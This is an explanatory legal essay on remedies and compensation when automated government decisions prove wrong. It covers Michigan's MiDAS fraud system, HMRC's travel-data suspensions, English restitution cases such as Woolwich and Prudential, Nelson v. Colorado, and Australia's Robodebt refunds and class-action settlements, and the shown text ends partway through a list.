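# Remedies and compensation when automated decisions are later found wrong

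## What counts as a wrong automated decision, and the kinds of remedy

Public bodies and companies use software to decide whether a person owes a debt, must pay a fine, keeps an account or gets a claim paid. An automated decision is a decision about a person that is made by software, or by a member of staff who mostly follows the software's output. Many of these systems don't learn from data but apply fixed rules, which are sometimes badly written. The deployer is the body or company that uses the system, and the vendor is the company that built or supplied it. A wrongful action is a penalty, removal, debt or refusal imposed on someone who should not have received it. When a wrongful action is discovered, someone has to decide what the person gets back, who pays, and who must start the process.

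In 2014 MiDAS, a computer system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud, produced a finding that an electrician named Brian Russell had cheated on his benefits. No human reviewed it. Michigan Engineering's *Built by humans. Ruled by computers* (2019) puts the total he was charged at about $22,000: a supposed overpayment of $4,300, the state's usual 400 per cent penalty of $17,200, and interest at 12 per cent. The agency began taking his tax refunds, and Russell first learned of the matter when one didn't arrive. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, the state took $11,000. Russell visited the agency's office and called it "probably hundreds of times", and when he got through he was told that he had missed the 30-day window to appeal. A university law clinic took his case, a judge dismissed the charge, and the agency refunded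 most of the money, though Russell said it still owed him about $1,500.

The seized refunds are the easiest part of his loss to count. He also spent hours on hold and waited several years. He cut back on treatment for his diabetes and for a time lived in a friend's basement. He declared bankruptcy, which damaged his credit score, and throughout he had an official finding of fraud against him. Such a finding can also cost a person income. A county sheriff's office refused to hire Carmelita Colvin, a Detroit-area woman with the same kind of finding, because of the fraud charge and the debt. In *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, Carr (2024) also describes foreclosed homes, repossessed vehicles and credit checks that people were still failing years later.

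### Three kinds of error

A decision can rest on wrong facts. Colvin's employer, who ran a cleaning company, told the agency that Colvin had quit, which would have disqualified her from benefits. Colvin believed the company had laid her off. At a hearing years later, Undark reports, the employer acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers. The law on people who quit was sound, but the agency applied it to Colvin because of a bad report.

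A decision can also be wrong because the system applies a wrong rule to correct facts, an error that better data would not prevent. Kevin Grifka, another Michigan electrician, reported earning $9,407.13 in the early weeks of a quarter, before he was laid off. According to the lawsuit he joined, the agency's system divided that sum by the quarter's 13 weeks and treated him as having earned $723.62 each week, including weeks when he was out of work and drawing benefits.

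A decision also counts as wrong if the deployer had no legal authority for the method used to make it. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* describes an Australian system that cancelled people's payments without the human discretion that the legislation required. Quality checks missed the problem for more than two years. An official might well have cancelled some of those payments anyway, but the cancellations were still unlawful because no official had exercised that discretion.

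Lastly, a decision can reach the correct outcome through an unfair procedure. Someone may owe the tax but get no reasons, or no chance to reply before the money is taken. De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* compares how eleven legal systems would treat a demand for extra tax and a fraud penalty when the only explanation given is that an algorithm produced it. In Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, the missing reasons would be enough to annul the demand, while in Germany and Estonia the authority's problem would be its lack of evidence.

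The kind of error determines what a successful challenge achieves. If the facts were wrong, correcting them changes the answer, and the debt should disappear for good. If the rule was wrong, or nobody had authority to apply it that way, then every decision that used it is in doubt, including those that nobody has challenged. A person who wins on procedure may get only a fresh decision. The legal systems that De Bellis studies differ on this. German, French and Austrian tax courts can work out the right amount themselves, while a Dutch court can tell the authority to decide again, and the authority may then repair its reasoning. So a taxpayer who did owe €1,000 can win the case and later owe €1,000 again. It is hard to see what compensation such a person should get for the tax itself, though they may have a good claim for the harm caused by having no warning.

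In English law, the available procedure can be badly suited to the complaint. Judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully, covers unfair procedure, decisions outside the body's legal powers and decisions that no reasonable body could have reached. Sales (2024) explains in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* that the court does not consider the merits and does not normally settle disputes of fact. Someone in Colvin's position, whose whole complaint is that her employer got the facts wrong, would therefore do better with an appeal to a body that can hear the evidence afresh. Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, also suggests that where an authority cannot explain how its system works, courts may have to presume the decision unlawful and have a human official make it again. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales,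 is less hopeful. Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* quotes its view that judicial review is "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions.

It is unclear which kind of error Russell suffered, since the agency never told him why it had accused him. The error may have been a false report, a faulty rule or both. Either way, the procedure was flawed, because he had no real chance to answer the accusation before he lost his refunds.

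### The remedies, worked through on one debt

Take Russell's figures in round numbers. The state demanded $22,000 and seized $11,000, which left $11,000 unpaid.

Reversal undoes the decision, so he no longer owes the unpaid $11,000 and the fraud finding comes off his record. Reversal alone does not return money the state has already taken, and a refund can take a long time to follow. Colvin told the broadcaster Michigan Public (2020) that she had won a court challenge to the finding against her but had not been refunded the $3,500 in tax money the state had seized.

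Restitution returns what the deployer gained from the wrong decision. For Russell, that is the $11,000. If $1,500 is still missing, he has got back about $9,500. Arguably, the state also gained the use of his money while holding it. If it had held the full sum for three years, simple interest at 12 per cent a year, the rate it applied to him, would have added $3,960.

Compensation is money for what the person lost, including losses beyond the sum the deployer took. Nobody has published a full account of Russell's losses, so suppose that bankruptcy cost him $1,500 in fees, poor credit added $2,500 to his later borrowing, and moving house cost $1,000. Compensation would then be $5,000 on top of the refund. The state gained nothing from these losses, so restitution doesn't cover them. The skipped diabetes treatment and the fraud label are harder to value because there is no receipt for either,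 and a legal system has to choose between putting a conventional figure on them and leaving them out. Michigan eventually paid both restitution and compensation. Carr describes reimbursements for lost benefits and then, in 2024, a $20 million settlement for the knock-on damage to roughly 3,000 people, a gross average of about $6,700 each.

A lump-sum payment gives everyone in a category the same fixed amount, without requiring proof of individual loss. If Michigan had sent $3,000 to each person it had falsely accused, Russell would have received $2,000 less than the invented bills above, while someone whose accusation lasted two weeks would probably have received more than they lost. But nobody would have had to find old bank letters or wait for an official to assess them.

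Penalties are paid to the state, so they don't compensate the person harmed. If a court or regulator fined a deployer $1 million for running a system like this, Russell would receive none of it. When the deployer is a public body, the fine may do little more than move money between public accounts, although the prospect of a fine may make other deployers more careful.

An order to change or stop the system can prevent future harm. Russell's law clinic helped him get one that barred further seizures, according to Michigan Engineering. It protected the roughly $11,000 that the state had yet to collect but did not return the roughly $11,000 already taken. Courts can also act against a whole system. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, was incompatible with the right to private life. Such a ruling protects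 people the system has not yet affected, but anyone who has already lost money needs a separate claim.

### Who pays, and who has to start

The deployer is usually the first to be held responsible. Australian statutes tend to make this explicit. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises those who commission legislation that a system's decision typically counts in law as the decision of a nominated minister, senior official or agency, which makes it hard to blame the computer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2019) points out that an agency that buys its system from someone else keeps the risks and has a contract to manage as well.

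The vendor may also pay, either because the deployer recovers money under that contract or because victims sue the vendor directly. In 2021 a federal judge allowed people whom Michigan had falsely accused to proceed with claims against two companies that had helped design and install its system, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Judge* (2021). The ruling did not establish that the companies owed anything. If a vendor or private deployer has liability insurance that covers the error, the insurer pays up to the policy's limit. If the deployer is a public body, taxpayers, including the victims, generally cover what it owes.

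The person who triggered the action could also be made to pay. Colvin's trouble began with her employer's report, and a legal system could make people who supply careless or false information bear part of the cost. Victims often bear some of the cost too, even when they win. Robert Nevins, a heavy equipment operator for the city of Lansing, won an order for the return of $6,000 in garnished wages but spent $2,000 on legal fees, Bridge Magazine reported. The garnishments pushed Nancy DeRocco into bankruptcy, and the bankruptcy court ordered her to pay the agency about $3,300. She risked never recovering that money because the law might treat the payments as voluntary.

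The victim usually has to take the first step in seeking a remedy. In France, Germany and the Netherlands, a taxpayer must ask the tax authority to reconsider a decision before going to court. This can work well enough when people know about the decision and can reach somebody. Michigan's auditor found that about 90 per cent of more than 260,000 calls to the unemployment agency in one month of 2014 went unanswered. Appeals also uncover only the errors that somebody contests, so the reversal rate (the share of challenged decisions that are overturned) can differ greatly from the error rate (the share of all decisions that are wrong).

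The alternative is for the deployer to find the affected people and put things right without waiting for a claim. A recent British case involved both arrangements. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) examined how HMRC, the UK tax authority, used flight records to look for parents who had moved abroad while still receiving Child Benefit. HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 people in 2025 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. By April 2026 it had confirmed that around 14,000 of them (59 per cent) were eligible. HMRC says that its staff, not software, decided to suspend payments, but the data match selected the people, and payments were suspended as soon as staff opened an enquiry.

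Once the problem was clear, HMRC checked the suspended claimants against payroll records and automatically reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November, with arrears. Those parents did not have to prove anything further. To get compensation, however, claimants had to show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people, or roughly one in 275 of the eligible claimants, at an average of about £63 each. HMRC pointed to the low total when the auditors asked about claimants' experience. But the figure is weak evidence of low harm, because it could be much the same if thousands of people had suffered a bad month and never asked for compensation.

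### One error, thousands of people

Software with a faulty rule repeats the same mistake whenever the same circumstances come up, whereas a tired clerk's mistakes are scattered. Grifka alleged in the lawsuit that the agency had charged other plaintiffs on the same erroneous calculation. In the HMRC case, the travel data was wrong in a few recognisable ways. Some people had booked a flight and then cancelled the trip. Others had flown out and come home by ferry or train, and residents of Northern Ireland had flown back to Ireland and crossed the land border, where no flight record would show their return.

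This regularity lets one bad design choice hurt so many people, but it also makes the damage unusually easy to trace. If every wrong decision came from the same step, a deployer that has kept its records can find everyone who went through that step and correct their cases together, as HMRC did with its payroll check. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Inquiry into the use and governance of artificial intelligence systems* asks Australian agencies that discover a systemic error to take roughly this approach by quickly establishing its scale, working out a fair way to fix past and future decisions, and helping staff explain matters to the people affected. HMRC also changed its process, and since March 2026 it has given claimants a month to show that they are eligible before it stops their payments.

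However, mass correction works better for restitution than for compensation. A program can quickly calculate every refund from the deployer's records of what it took from each person. Compensation also depends on what happened to people as a result, such as whether they missed a mortgage payment, lost a job offer or stopped buying medicine, and the deployer has no record of that. Because the same error harms thousands of people in different ways, the deployer must either ask each person about their losses or pay everyone a flat sum that will be wrong for most of them.

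## Refunds of money taken without legal authority

Even if a deployer's records show exactly how much it took from each person, the law may not oblige it to repay the money. Until 1992, English law was unclear on whether even unlawful taxes had to be repaid. The case that resolved this did not involve software, and the claimant could afford very good lawyers.

### Woolwich and repayment as of right

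In 1986 the Inland Revenue, then the UK's tax authority, demanded tax from building societies (lenders owned by their savers and borrowers) under new regulations. The Woolwich Equitable Building Society believed the regulations were unlawful. It paid anyway, in three instalments totalling about £57 million, and said each time that it did not accept the demand. The day after the first payment it applied for judicial review. In July 1987 Mr Justice Nolan, in the High Court, declared the relevant regulations void, and the Revenue returned the £57 million with interest from the date of his ruling.

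Woolwich wanted interest for the earlier months too. Under the statute quoted in the House of Lords' *Woolwich Equitable Building Society v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1992), a court could add interest only to a debt, starting when the right to claim that debt arose. The court therefore had to decide whether the Revenue had owed Woolwich the £57 million from the day it received the money. If it had, interest ran from that day. The Revenue's lawyers argued that it had never owed the money and had returned it "as a matter of grace".

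The law already let people recover money they had paid by mistake or under duress, but Woolwich could rely on neither. It had made no mistake, since it was convinced that the tax was not due, and in any case the courts then allowed recovery only for mistakes of fact, not of law. Nolan also found none of the pressure that the older cases required for duress. Yet he accepted that Woolwich had "little choice but to make the three payments". It would have been the only building society refusing to pay, and being publicly sued for the tax might have made people doubt its finances. If it had withheld the money and lost, it would have owed far more interest than it could have earned by investing the £57 million. Someone who receives a computer-generated debt letter faces much the same choice, usually without the means to litigate.

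In *Woolwich Equitable Building Society v Inland Revenue Commissioners (2)*, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, found for Woolwich by three votes to two. Lord Goff held that when a citizen pays a tax or other levy that a public authority had no power to demand, the money is "prima facie recoverable by the citizen as of right". He reasoned that only Parliament has been able to authorise taxes since the Bill of Rights of 1688, and that this rule means little if the government may keep what it collects without authority. He also noted that a tax demand has the coercive power of the state behind it, and thought it strange to "penalise the good citizen, whose natural instinct is to trust the revenue". The two dissenters thought that existing law did not support the claim. Lord Slynn answered the concern about judges making law by saying that Parliament could restrict the new right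 if policy required it.

The claimant therefore has to prove that the authority lacked the power, but not anything about their own state of mind. In England this would largely remove the risk Nancy DeRocco faced in Michigan, that a court would treat her payments as voluntary. In *Test Claimants in the Franked Investment Income Group Litigation* (2012) the UK Supreme Court added that claimants can recover even if the authority sent no demand, so long as they paid because a statute appeared to require it. That would presumably help people who pay because an online account shows a sum as due. A welfare debt, such as those Australia refunded after its Robodebt scheme, is not obviously a "levy". But Lord Goff's reasons apply to it at least as strongly, because the state can often collect such a debt by cutting the person's next benefit payment.

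### What a claimant must show, and the defences

English lawyers usually treat refunds as part of the law of unjust enrichment. The claimant must show that the defendant was enriched, that the enrichment came at the claimant's expense, and that something, such as mistake or duress, makes it unjust. Lawyers call this last element the unjust factor. In Woolwich, the Revenue plainly had £57 million that Woolwich had lost, so the difficulty was identifying the unjust factor. Ho (1993), in *Beyond Restitution and into Public Law*, points out that the three judges in the majority could not agree on one. Lord Browne-Wilkinson relied on Woolwich having received nothing in return, Lord Slynn saw something close to duress, and Lord Goff appealed to justice in general.

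Ho thinks their search was unnecessary. If a public authority wrongly took over a building, a court would order it out without asking whether it had profited. In Ho's view, an order to return money brings the authority back within its powers in the same way. Alder (2018), in *Restitution in public law*, likewise argues that the Woolwich right is a free-standing principle of public law. This dispute affects which excuses a public body can offer for keeping the money.

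One possible defence is change of position. A recipient who has spent the money in good faith, in a way that would make repayment unfair, may be able to keep some of it. The usual example is someone who receives £1,000 by mistake and gives it to charity before learning of the error. Governments have nearly always spent what they collect, so a generous version of this defence would defeat most refund claims. According to *‘But We’ve Spent the Money’*, German law bars the tax authority from using its equivalent defence, while English law on the point is still developing. If Ho is right, the defence should not apply here, because spending the money doesn't make the demand lawful.

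Passing on is the argument that the claimant has already shifted the cost to someone else. A shop that adds an unlawful tax to its prices has lost little, and a refund would give it money that came from its customers. Ho regards this argument as irrelevant too, and notes that judges in Canada and Australia have rejected it, though the customers might have a claim against the shop. The defence matters mainly to businesses, since a person repaying a false welfare debt has no customers to charge. Ho would also sharply limit the older rule that someone who gives in to an honest claim can't later ask for the money back.

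Finally, a public body may argue that refunding everyone would disrupt public finances. Ho treats this as an open question that requires weighing legality against harm to the public. The argument is probably the most serious objection to mass refunds of automated debts, but it is awkward for a court to accept because it gives more protection to deployers that have wrongly charged more people.

### Interest on the refund

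Once a court has ordered a refund, the remaining question is what the deployer owes for having had the money in the meantime. Simple interest is charged on the original sum alone, whereas compound interest is also charged on the interest that has built up. For £1,000 at an assumed 5 per cent a year, compounded annually, the two methods give these amounts:

| Time before repayment | Simple interest | Compound interest | Difference |
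|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | £150 | £158 | £8 |
| 10 years | £500 | £629 | £129 |
| 40 years | £2,000 | £6,040 | £4,040 |

In Sempra Metals (2007), the House of Lords allowed compound interest as part of restitution. The company had paid a tax too early and later set it against tax that it did owe, so no principal was left to refund. The majority held that the Revenue had received two benefits, the money and the chance to use it. Lord Nicholls compared the early payment to a huge interest-free loan. The judges valued the use of the money at what the government would have paid to borrow the same amount, and they compounded the interest because lenders do.

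This reasoning exposed the tax authority to large claims, because taxpayers who had paid under a mistake about the law could sometimes claim for payments going back to 1973, the year the UK joined what became the European Union. In the Littlewoods case, about overpaid value added tax on catalogue sales, the tax authority put the difference between simple and compound interest for all the pending claims at £17 billion. The Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that simple interest gave the taxpayers an adequate indemnity under EU law. In 2018 it rejected Sempra's reasoning on interest as part of restitution, but it left in place a separate point from that case, that a court can award compound interest as damages for a foreseeable loss.

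*Prudential Assurance Company Ltd v Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (Mance, Reed and Hodge, 2018) starts with the example of someone who pays £1,000 by mistake on 1 April. If the recipient returns £1,000 the same day, restitution is complete. If the recipient waits until 1 May, the payer has transferred nothing more in the meantime, and the recipient has only been late in paying a debt. A statute allows simple interest to compensate the payer for being without the money during the delay. Mance and colleagues found support in a rule from 1760 that a defendant "can be liable no further than the money he has received".

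Georgiou, in *Prudential Assurance v HMRC*, calls the decision a "stunning volte-face" because the court had reversed itself after only 11 years. The new reasoning is tidy but fits poorly with ordinary commercial life, where a month's use of £1,000 has a price. The judgment, however, quotes the scholar Andrew Burrows's objection that awarding compound interest on all the mistaken payments amounted to assuming that the Revenue would otherwise have borrowed the same sums for five decades.

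For most people with a wrongful debt, the difference between simple and compound interest is far smaller than the billions at stake overall. On £1,000 held for three years, compounding adds £8. Even at the 12 per cent that Michigan charged Brian Russell, it would add only about $490 to the $3,960 of simple interest on his $11,000. It matters much more to them whether they get any interest, and whether they get the refund without having to sue.

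### Nelson and the cost of getting a refund

The US Supreme Court dealt with that last problem in Nelson v. Colorado in 2017. Colorado had convicted two people, Nelson and Madden, and collected court costs, fees and restitution (money a convicted person pays towards a victim's losses) from them. Courts later overturned the convictions. The Federalist Society's *Nelson v. Colorado* recounts that a second trial ended in Nelson's acquittal and that the state chose not to retry Madden. When they asked for their money back, the Colorado Supreme Court held that they could recover it only under the state's Exoneration Act, a statute for compensating people the state had wrongly convicted. The Act required them to bring a separate civil case and prove their innocence by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard.

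Justice Ginsburg's majority opinion held that this denied them due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. She applied the three-part test from Mathews v. Eldridge, a 1976 case about stopping disability benefits. Courts using the test weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk that the procedure will wrongly deprive them of it, and the government's interest. Nelson and Madden had an obvious interest in their own money. The risk of error was high because they had to prove their innocence after courts had invalidated their convictions. The state had no legitimate interest in keeping money it no longer had any claim to. SCOTUSblog's *States can’t keep money they collect pursuant to subsequently overturned convictions* adds that a lawyer would cost too much to make small claims worth bringing, and that the Act offered no refund at all for invalid misdemeanour convictions.

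In the majority's view, Colorado's basic error was to treat a refund as compensation. Returning a person's fees after their conviction is overturned is not compensation, just as releasing them from prison is not. A state may impose only "minimal procedures" on such refunds. Fairfax (2017), in *Guilty Enough*, takes this to mean that a state can probably ask people to fill in a form but cannot ask them to prove their innocence.

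Justice Alito agreed with the outcome but would have used a narrower test, and he doubted that the Constitution always requires a state to refund victim restitution. Justice Thomas, the only dissenter, argued that the court should first have asked whether Nelson and Madden had any property right in money they had already handed over. If such a right came from Colorado law, it came with the conditions Colorado attached, and Thomas has long held that the due process clause creates no substantive rights of its own. As SCOTUSblog observes, the other justices assumed a right to the money without saying where it came from. Thomas had therefore found a real gap, which Woolwich fills in English law by making the money repayable.

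Nelson doesn't directly decide cases like Michigan's seized tax refunds, because an administrative finding of fraud is not a conviction. But the Mathews test also applies outside criminal cases. If a judge had cancelled a debt, an agency would have trouble explaining what interest it protected by making people prove they had never owed it. Colorado had passed a law providing for automatic refunds before the Supreme Court ruled in Nelson.

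### Losses that a refund does not reach

Nelson and Madden won because the majority distinguished a refund from compensation, but this also meant that they got back only their fees, with nothing for time in prison or lost earnings. Fairfax raises the possibility that other people might use the decision to seek lost wages or lawyers' fees, but the same distinction makes that look difficult.

The English rules are similarly limited to returning money that the decision-maker received. A platform that wrongly removes someone's post usually receives no money from them, so there is nothing to refund. Wages from a lost job aren't covered either, because the decision-maker never received them.

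A benefit that the state never paid is harder to classify, because the state does have more money than it should. Mance and colleagues discuss a close parallel, in which someone who fails to pay £1,000 due under a contract still has the £1,000, but the money was theirs to begin with and never passed to them from the creditor. By the same logic, a person whose benefit was wrongly stopped must claim the arrears under the benefits legislation rather than in unjust enrichment, and the arrears won't cover the rent they missed.

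Ho only raises the question of whether the Woolwich right could cover such losses. If the right's purpose is to undo an unlawful act, paying for the harm the act caused might count as part of undoing it. A large obstacle is that English courts do not award damages merely because a public body acted unlawfully. The claimant needs a private claim such as negligence, or must prove misfeasance in public office, which involves a deliberate or reckless abuse of power.

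Another possibility is to recover what the deployer saved. A body that drops human review of its software's decisions saves staff costs on every case, and it may save far more than it collects from the people it wrongs. In *Disgorgement Damages for Accidents*, Cooter and Porat (2015) propose that damages should equal the injurer's gain from skipping a precaution, divided by the probability of being held liable. Their argument is general and does not address automated decisions.

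Suppose a human check costs £30 and would catch every error, one unchecked decision in 50 is wrong, and every victim claims successfully. Damages equal to the money saved by skipping checks would be £30 × 50, or £1,500 per error, so the deployer would gain nothing by skipping them. If each error causes £4,000 of harm, ordinary compensation would also deter the deployer from skipping checks, but it would pay more for each error.

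But if only one victim in ten claims, the deployer pays £4,000 in compensation per 500 decisions and saves £15,000 by skipping the checks, so it would do better to leave the errors in. Under Cooter and Porat's formula, the single successful claimant would receive £15,000, which removes that incentive. HMRC made 51 compensation payments when some 14,000 parents were eligible, which suggests that low claim rates are realistic.

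The formula's strength in that example also makes it hard to accept as restitution. The £15,000 is nearly four times what the claimant lost, most of the savings behind it came from decisions about other people, and none of it came from the claimant. The judges in Prudential did not discuss savings of this sort, but they held that a causal link between one person's loss and another's benefit is not enough without a transfer of value between them. A court would also have to decide how much checking the deployer should have done and what it would have cost, which is harder than finding the amount of a refund on a bank statement.

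There is some precedent for taking away a wrongdoer's gains. *Disgorgement for Accidents* (Cooter and Porat, 2024) describes the usual rules, under which damages match the injurer's gain if the wrong is intentional and the victim's loss if it is an accident. Automated errors do not fit neatly into either category. A deployer that drops its checks, knowing that 2 per cent of decisions will be wrong, deliberately chooses to save money but does not intend any particular mistake. A legislature could decide to treat that choice like an intentional wrong and base damages on the savings. An English court applying Prudential would struggle to reach the same result through unjust enrichment law.

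## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated system that the Australian government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to reclaim welfare payments. The system compared two sets of income records and applied an arithmetical rule; it did not learn from data. The government later admitted that this method gave it no proper legal basis for the debts. According to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of roughly A$1,970 each, and refunded most of that money in 2020. Compensation for the wider harm took far longer to arrange, and some people will not receive theirs until 2028.

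### How averaging produced a false debt

Australian unemployment and student benefits fall as a person's earnings in each fortnight rise, and recipients report those earnings to Centrelink, the government's welfare service. The tax office holds income totals for longer periods. Robodebt divided such a total evenly across the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's income in each one. According to the Royal Commission text that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, the period was often based on the employment dates the employer had given.

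Suppose a student works full time for 10 fortnights, earns A$1,300 in each and claims no benefit. For the other 16 fortnights of the year she has no work, claims the benefit and correctly reports zero income. Her employer lists her as an employee all year and reports her annual income as A$13,000. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, she may earn A$100 a fortnight before it is reduced, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

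| | 10 fortnights in work | 16 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$1,300 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | Not relevant | A$350 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | None | A$200 |

Over 16 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to A$3,200. She owes nothing, and every figure the tax office and Centrelink held about her was correct.

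Averaging works for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, an academic who analysed the method for the Royal Commission, explains at Austaxpolicy that it was particularly unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He told ANU Reporter (*income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*) that he noticed the problem in 2017 and thought "they can't possibly have done that".

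The government did not check the averaged figure before relying on it. Centrelink automatically sent the person a letter about the mismatch, asking them to confirm or update their income. One version of the letter gave them 28 days. If they didn't reply, or didn't send enough evidence, the system treated their original reports as wrong and raised the debt. The student would have to disprove an income that Centrelink had no evidence she had earned, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier. Murphy notes that people often found it very hard to get these records. If she failed, the government could take the money from her later benefits or her bank account, or seize her tax refund. It also used private debt collectors.

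### From single appeals to mass refunds

By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, had rejected income averaging in about 29 cases. These rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the government kept using the same method to calculate other people's debts. It also didn't appeal to a court that could have settled the question. Murphy observes that changing the method or appealing could have prevented much of the hardship.

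In a test case called Amato, the government consented on 27 November 2019 to a declaration that Amato's debt was invalid, because averaged tax data was not enough to satisfy an official that the money was owed. The same reasoning applied to every other debt that rested on averaging alone. That month the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged data, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

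Eight days before the concession, the law firm Gordon Legal had started a class action. The lead applicant was Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government had twice pursued for a debt of more than A$14,000. In its defence, the government accepted that averaging gave it no legal basis for a debt, but denied that it had to return the money. It argued that some people had in fact been overpaid benefits, so it was entitled to keep what they had repaid.

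Murphy thought this argument was weak because the government had gathered no evidence of genuine debts except for the named applicants, and if anyone did owe money, the government could still prove the debt through the normal procedure. He also expected Australian courts to follow the English Woolwich decision on unlawful taxes and apply it to welfare debts. No court had to rule on either point, because the government gave way.

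On 29 May 2020 Stuart Robert, the minister for government services, announced that the government would refund everything people had paid towards debts raised wholly or partly by averaging, along with any interest and recovery fees it had charged. Refunds began in late July and had reached A$707.9 million by early December. By March 2021 the government had also cancelled the debts of 50,518 of the roughly 52,000 people who had never paid anything. Nobody had to prove their actual earnings. The student in the example would have got her money back, and so would someone who had been overpaid but whose debt Centrelink had never properly calculated. Murphy said he could not know why the government had changed its mind, but he thought it reasonable to infer that the approaching trial was a factor.

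### Why the 2021 settlement was small

The class action continued after the refunds and settled on the first day of trial, in November 2020, for A$112 million including legal costs. Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. It averaged A$284 for each of about 394,000 eligible people, before deducting A$8.4 million in legal costs. The payments were made in 2022 and varied in size. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* explains that the agency, which runs Centrelink, paid simple interest for each day a person had been without their money, plus an additional amount.

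The sum was small mainly because the refunds had already met most of the restitution claim, leaving only interest. The court had appointed a barrister, known as a contradictor, to test the settlement on behalf of the group. She estimated that simple interest on A$721 million could range from A$13 million (1.8 per cent for one year) to A$195 million (9 per cent for three years). Murphy thought a court would probably use a rate of about 5.5 per cent, which gave a range of A$40 million to A$119 million. By that standard A$112 million was a good result, especially as the government argued that interest should run only from when it set each debt aside.

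People whose debts had harmed their health or led to the loss of their home needed a different claim, so the class action also alleged negligence. The applicants had to show that the government owed welfare recipients a duty of care. Earlier courts had refused to recognise such a duty, partly because recipients could appeal against a wrong decision. That reasoning looks weak in this case, because 29 successful appeals had so little effect. But Murphy thought the precedents made the applicants unlikely to establish the duty at trial. He also doubted that negligence law would compensate distress that fell short of a recognised psychiatric illness, and none of the six applicants had provided medical evidence of such an illness.

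The applicants also sought exemplary damages, which punish a defendant for outrageous conduct. They alleged that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. Neither side planned to call those people as witnesses, so the allegation depended on government documents. Murphy had no doubt that the ministers and officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but the documents the applicants relied on did not convince him that they actually knew it was unlawful. He said that incompetence is usually a better explanation than conspiracy.

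### How the Royal Commission reopened the case

In August 2022 the government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and the Commission heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Many of the documents had not been available to the applicants' lawyers in 2021.

Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the Commission's account of how the legal advice was dropped. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. In February 2015, officials told ministers in a briefing that, on the department's advice, the law would need to change. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister,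 signed the briefing. By 3 March, however, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal stating that no new legislation was required and, falsely, that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The government expected the package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The Commission found that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the advice had apparently been reversed. It also concluded that by the beginning of 2017, almost three years before the scheme ended, it had become apparent that the scheme was probably illegal.

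This evidence made it possible to bring a claim for misfeasance in public office. The claimant must show that a public officer did something invalid while purportedly carrying out their duties, and that the officer knew it was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The officer must also have intended harm, known that harm was likely, or been recklessly indifferent to the risk, and the act must have caused the claimant damage. The claim named five senior public servants as the wrongdoers, but no ministers. It was attractive because it did not depend on a duty of care, which was the weakest part of the negligence case.

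| Legal route | What claimants had to prove | What it could cover | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restitution | The government took their money without legal authority | The money and interest | The government refunded the money, and the 2021 settlement mostly covered interest |
| Negligence | The government owed them a duty of care and carelessly caused a loss that the law recognises | Financial loss and, doubtfully, distress | Murphy thought it weak |
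| Misfeasance in public office | An official knew of, or was reckless about, both the illegality and the harm | Wider financial loss, psychiatric injury and aggravated damages | The applicants added it in 2026 and settled it without a trial |

The 2021 settlement prevented group members from suing again over the same events, so two of them, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal against its approval instead. They asked for permission in September 2024, more than three years after Murphy had approved the settlement, and argued that he could not have found the sum reasonable if he had seen the new evidence. The government agreed to a new settlement in Knox v Commonwealth after two days of mediation in July 2025, so the court never heard that argument.

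Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, after setting aside the 2021 approval with both sides' consent. He thought the main difficulty at trial would have been proving what individual officials had known, though the case was stronger for the period from 2017. If the claimants had proved that knowledge, he expected "smooth sailing" in holding the government liable for its employees. The government settled without admitting liability, so no court has found that any official committed misfeasance.

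### What the 2026 settlement covers

The government agreed to provide A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million to administer the payments and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. These amounts, up to A$548.5 million in total, are in addition to the refunds and the A$112 million from the earlier settlement. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, describes the agreement as the largest class action settlement in the country's history.

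Most eligible people can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for people from whom the government collected more than they lawfully owed, and they don't have to prove any further loss. It is A$1,000 for people who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, but they must show that the unlawful debt caused them some other loss.

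An individual assessment can lead to a much larger payment but requires evidence. Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* sets out the kinds of loss it covers:

- financial loss beyond the debt itself and the interest on it
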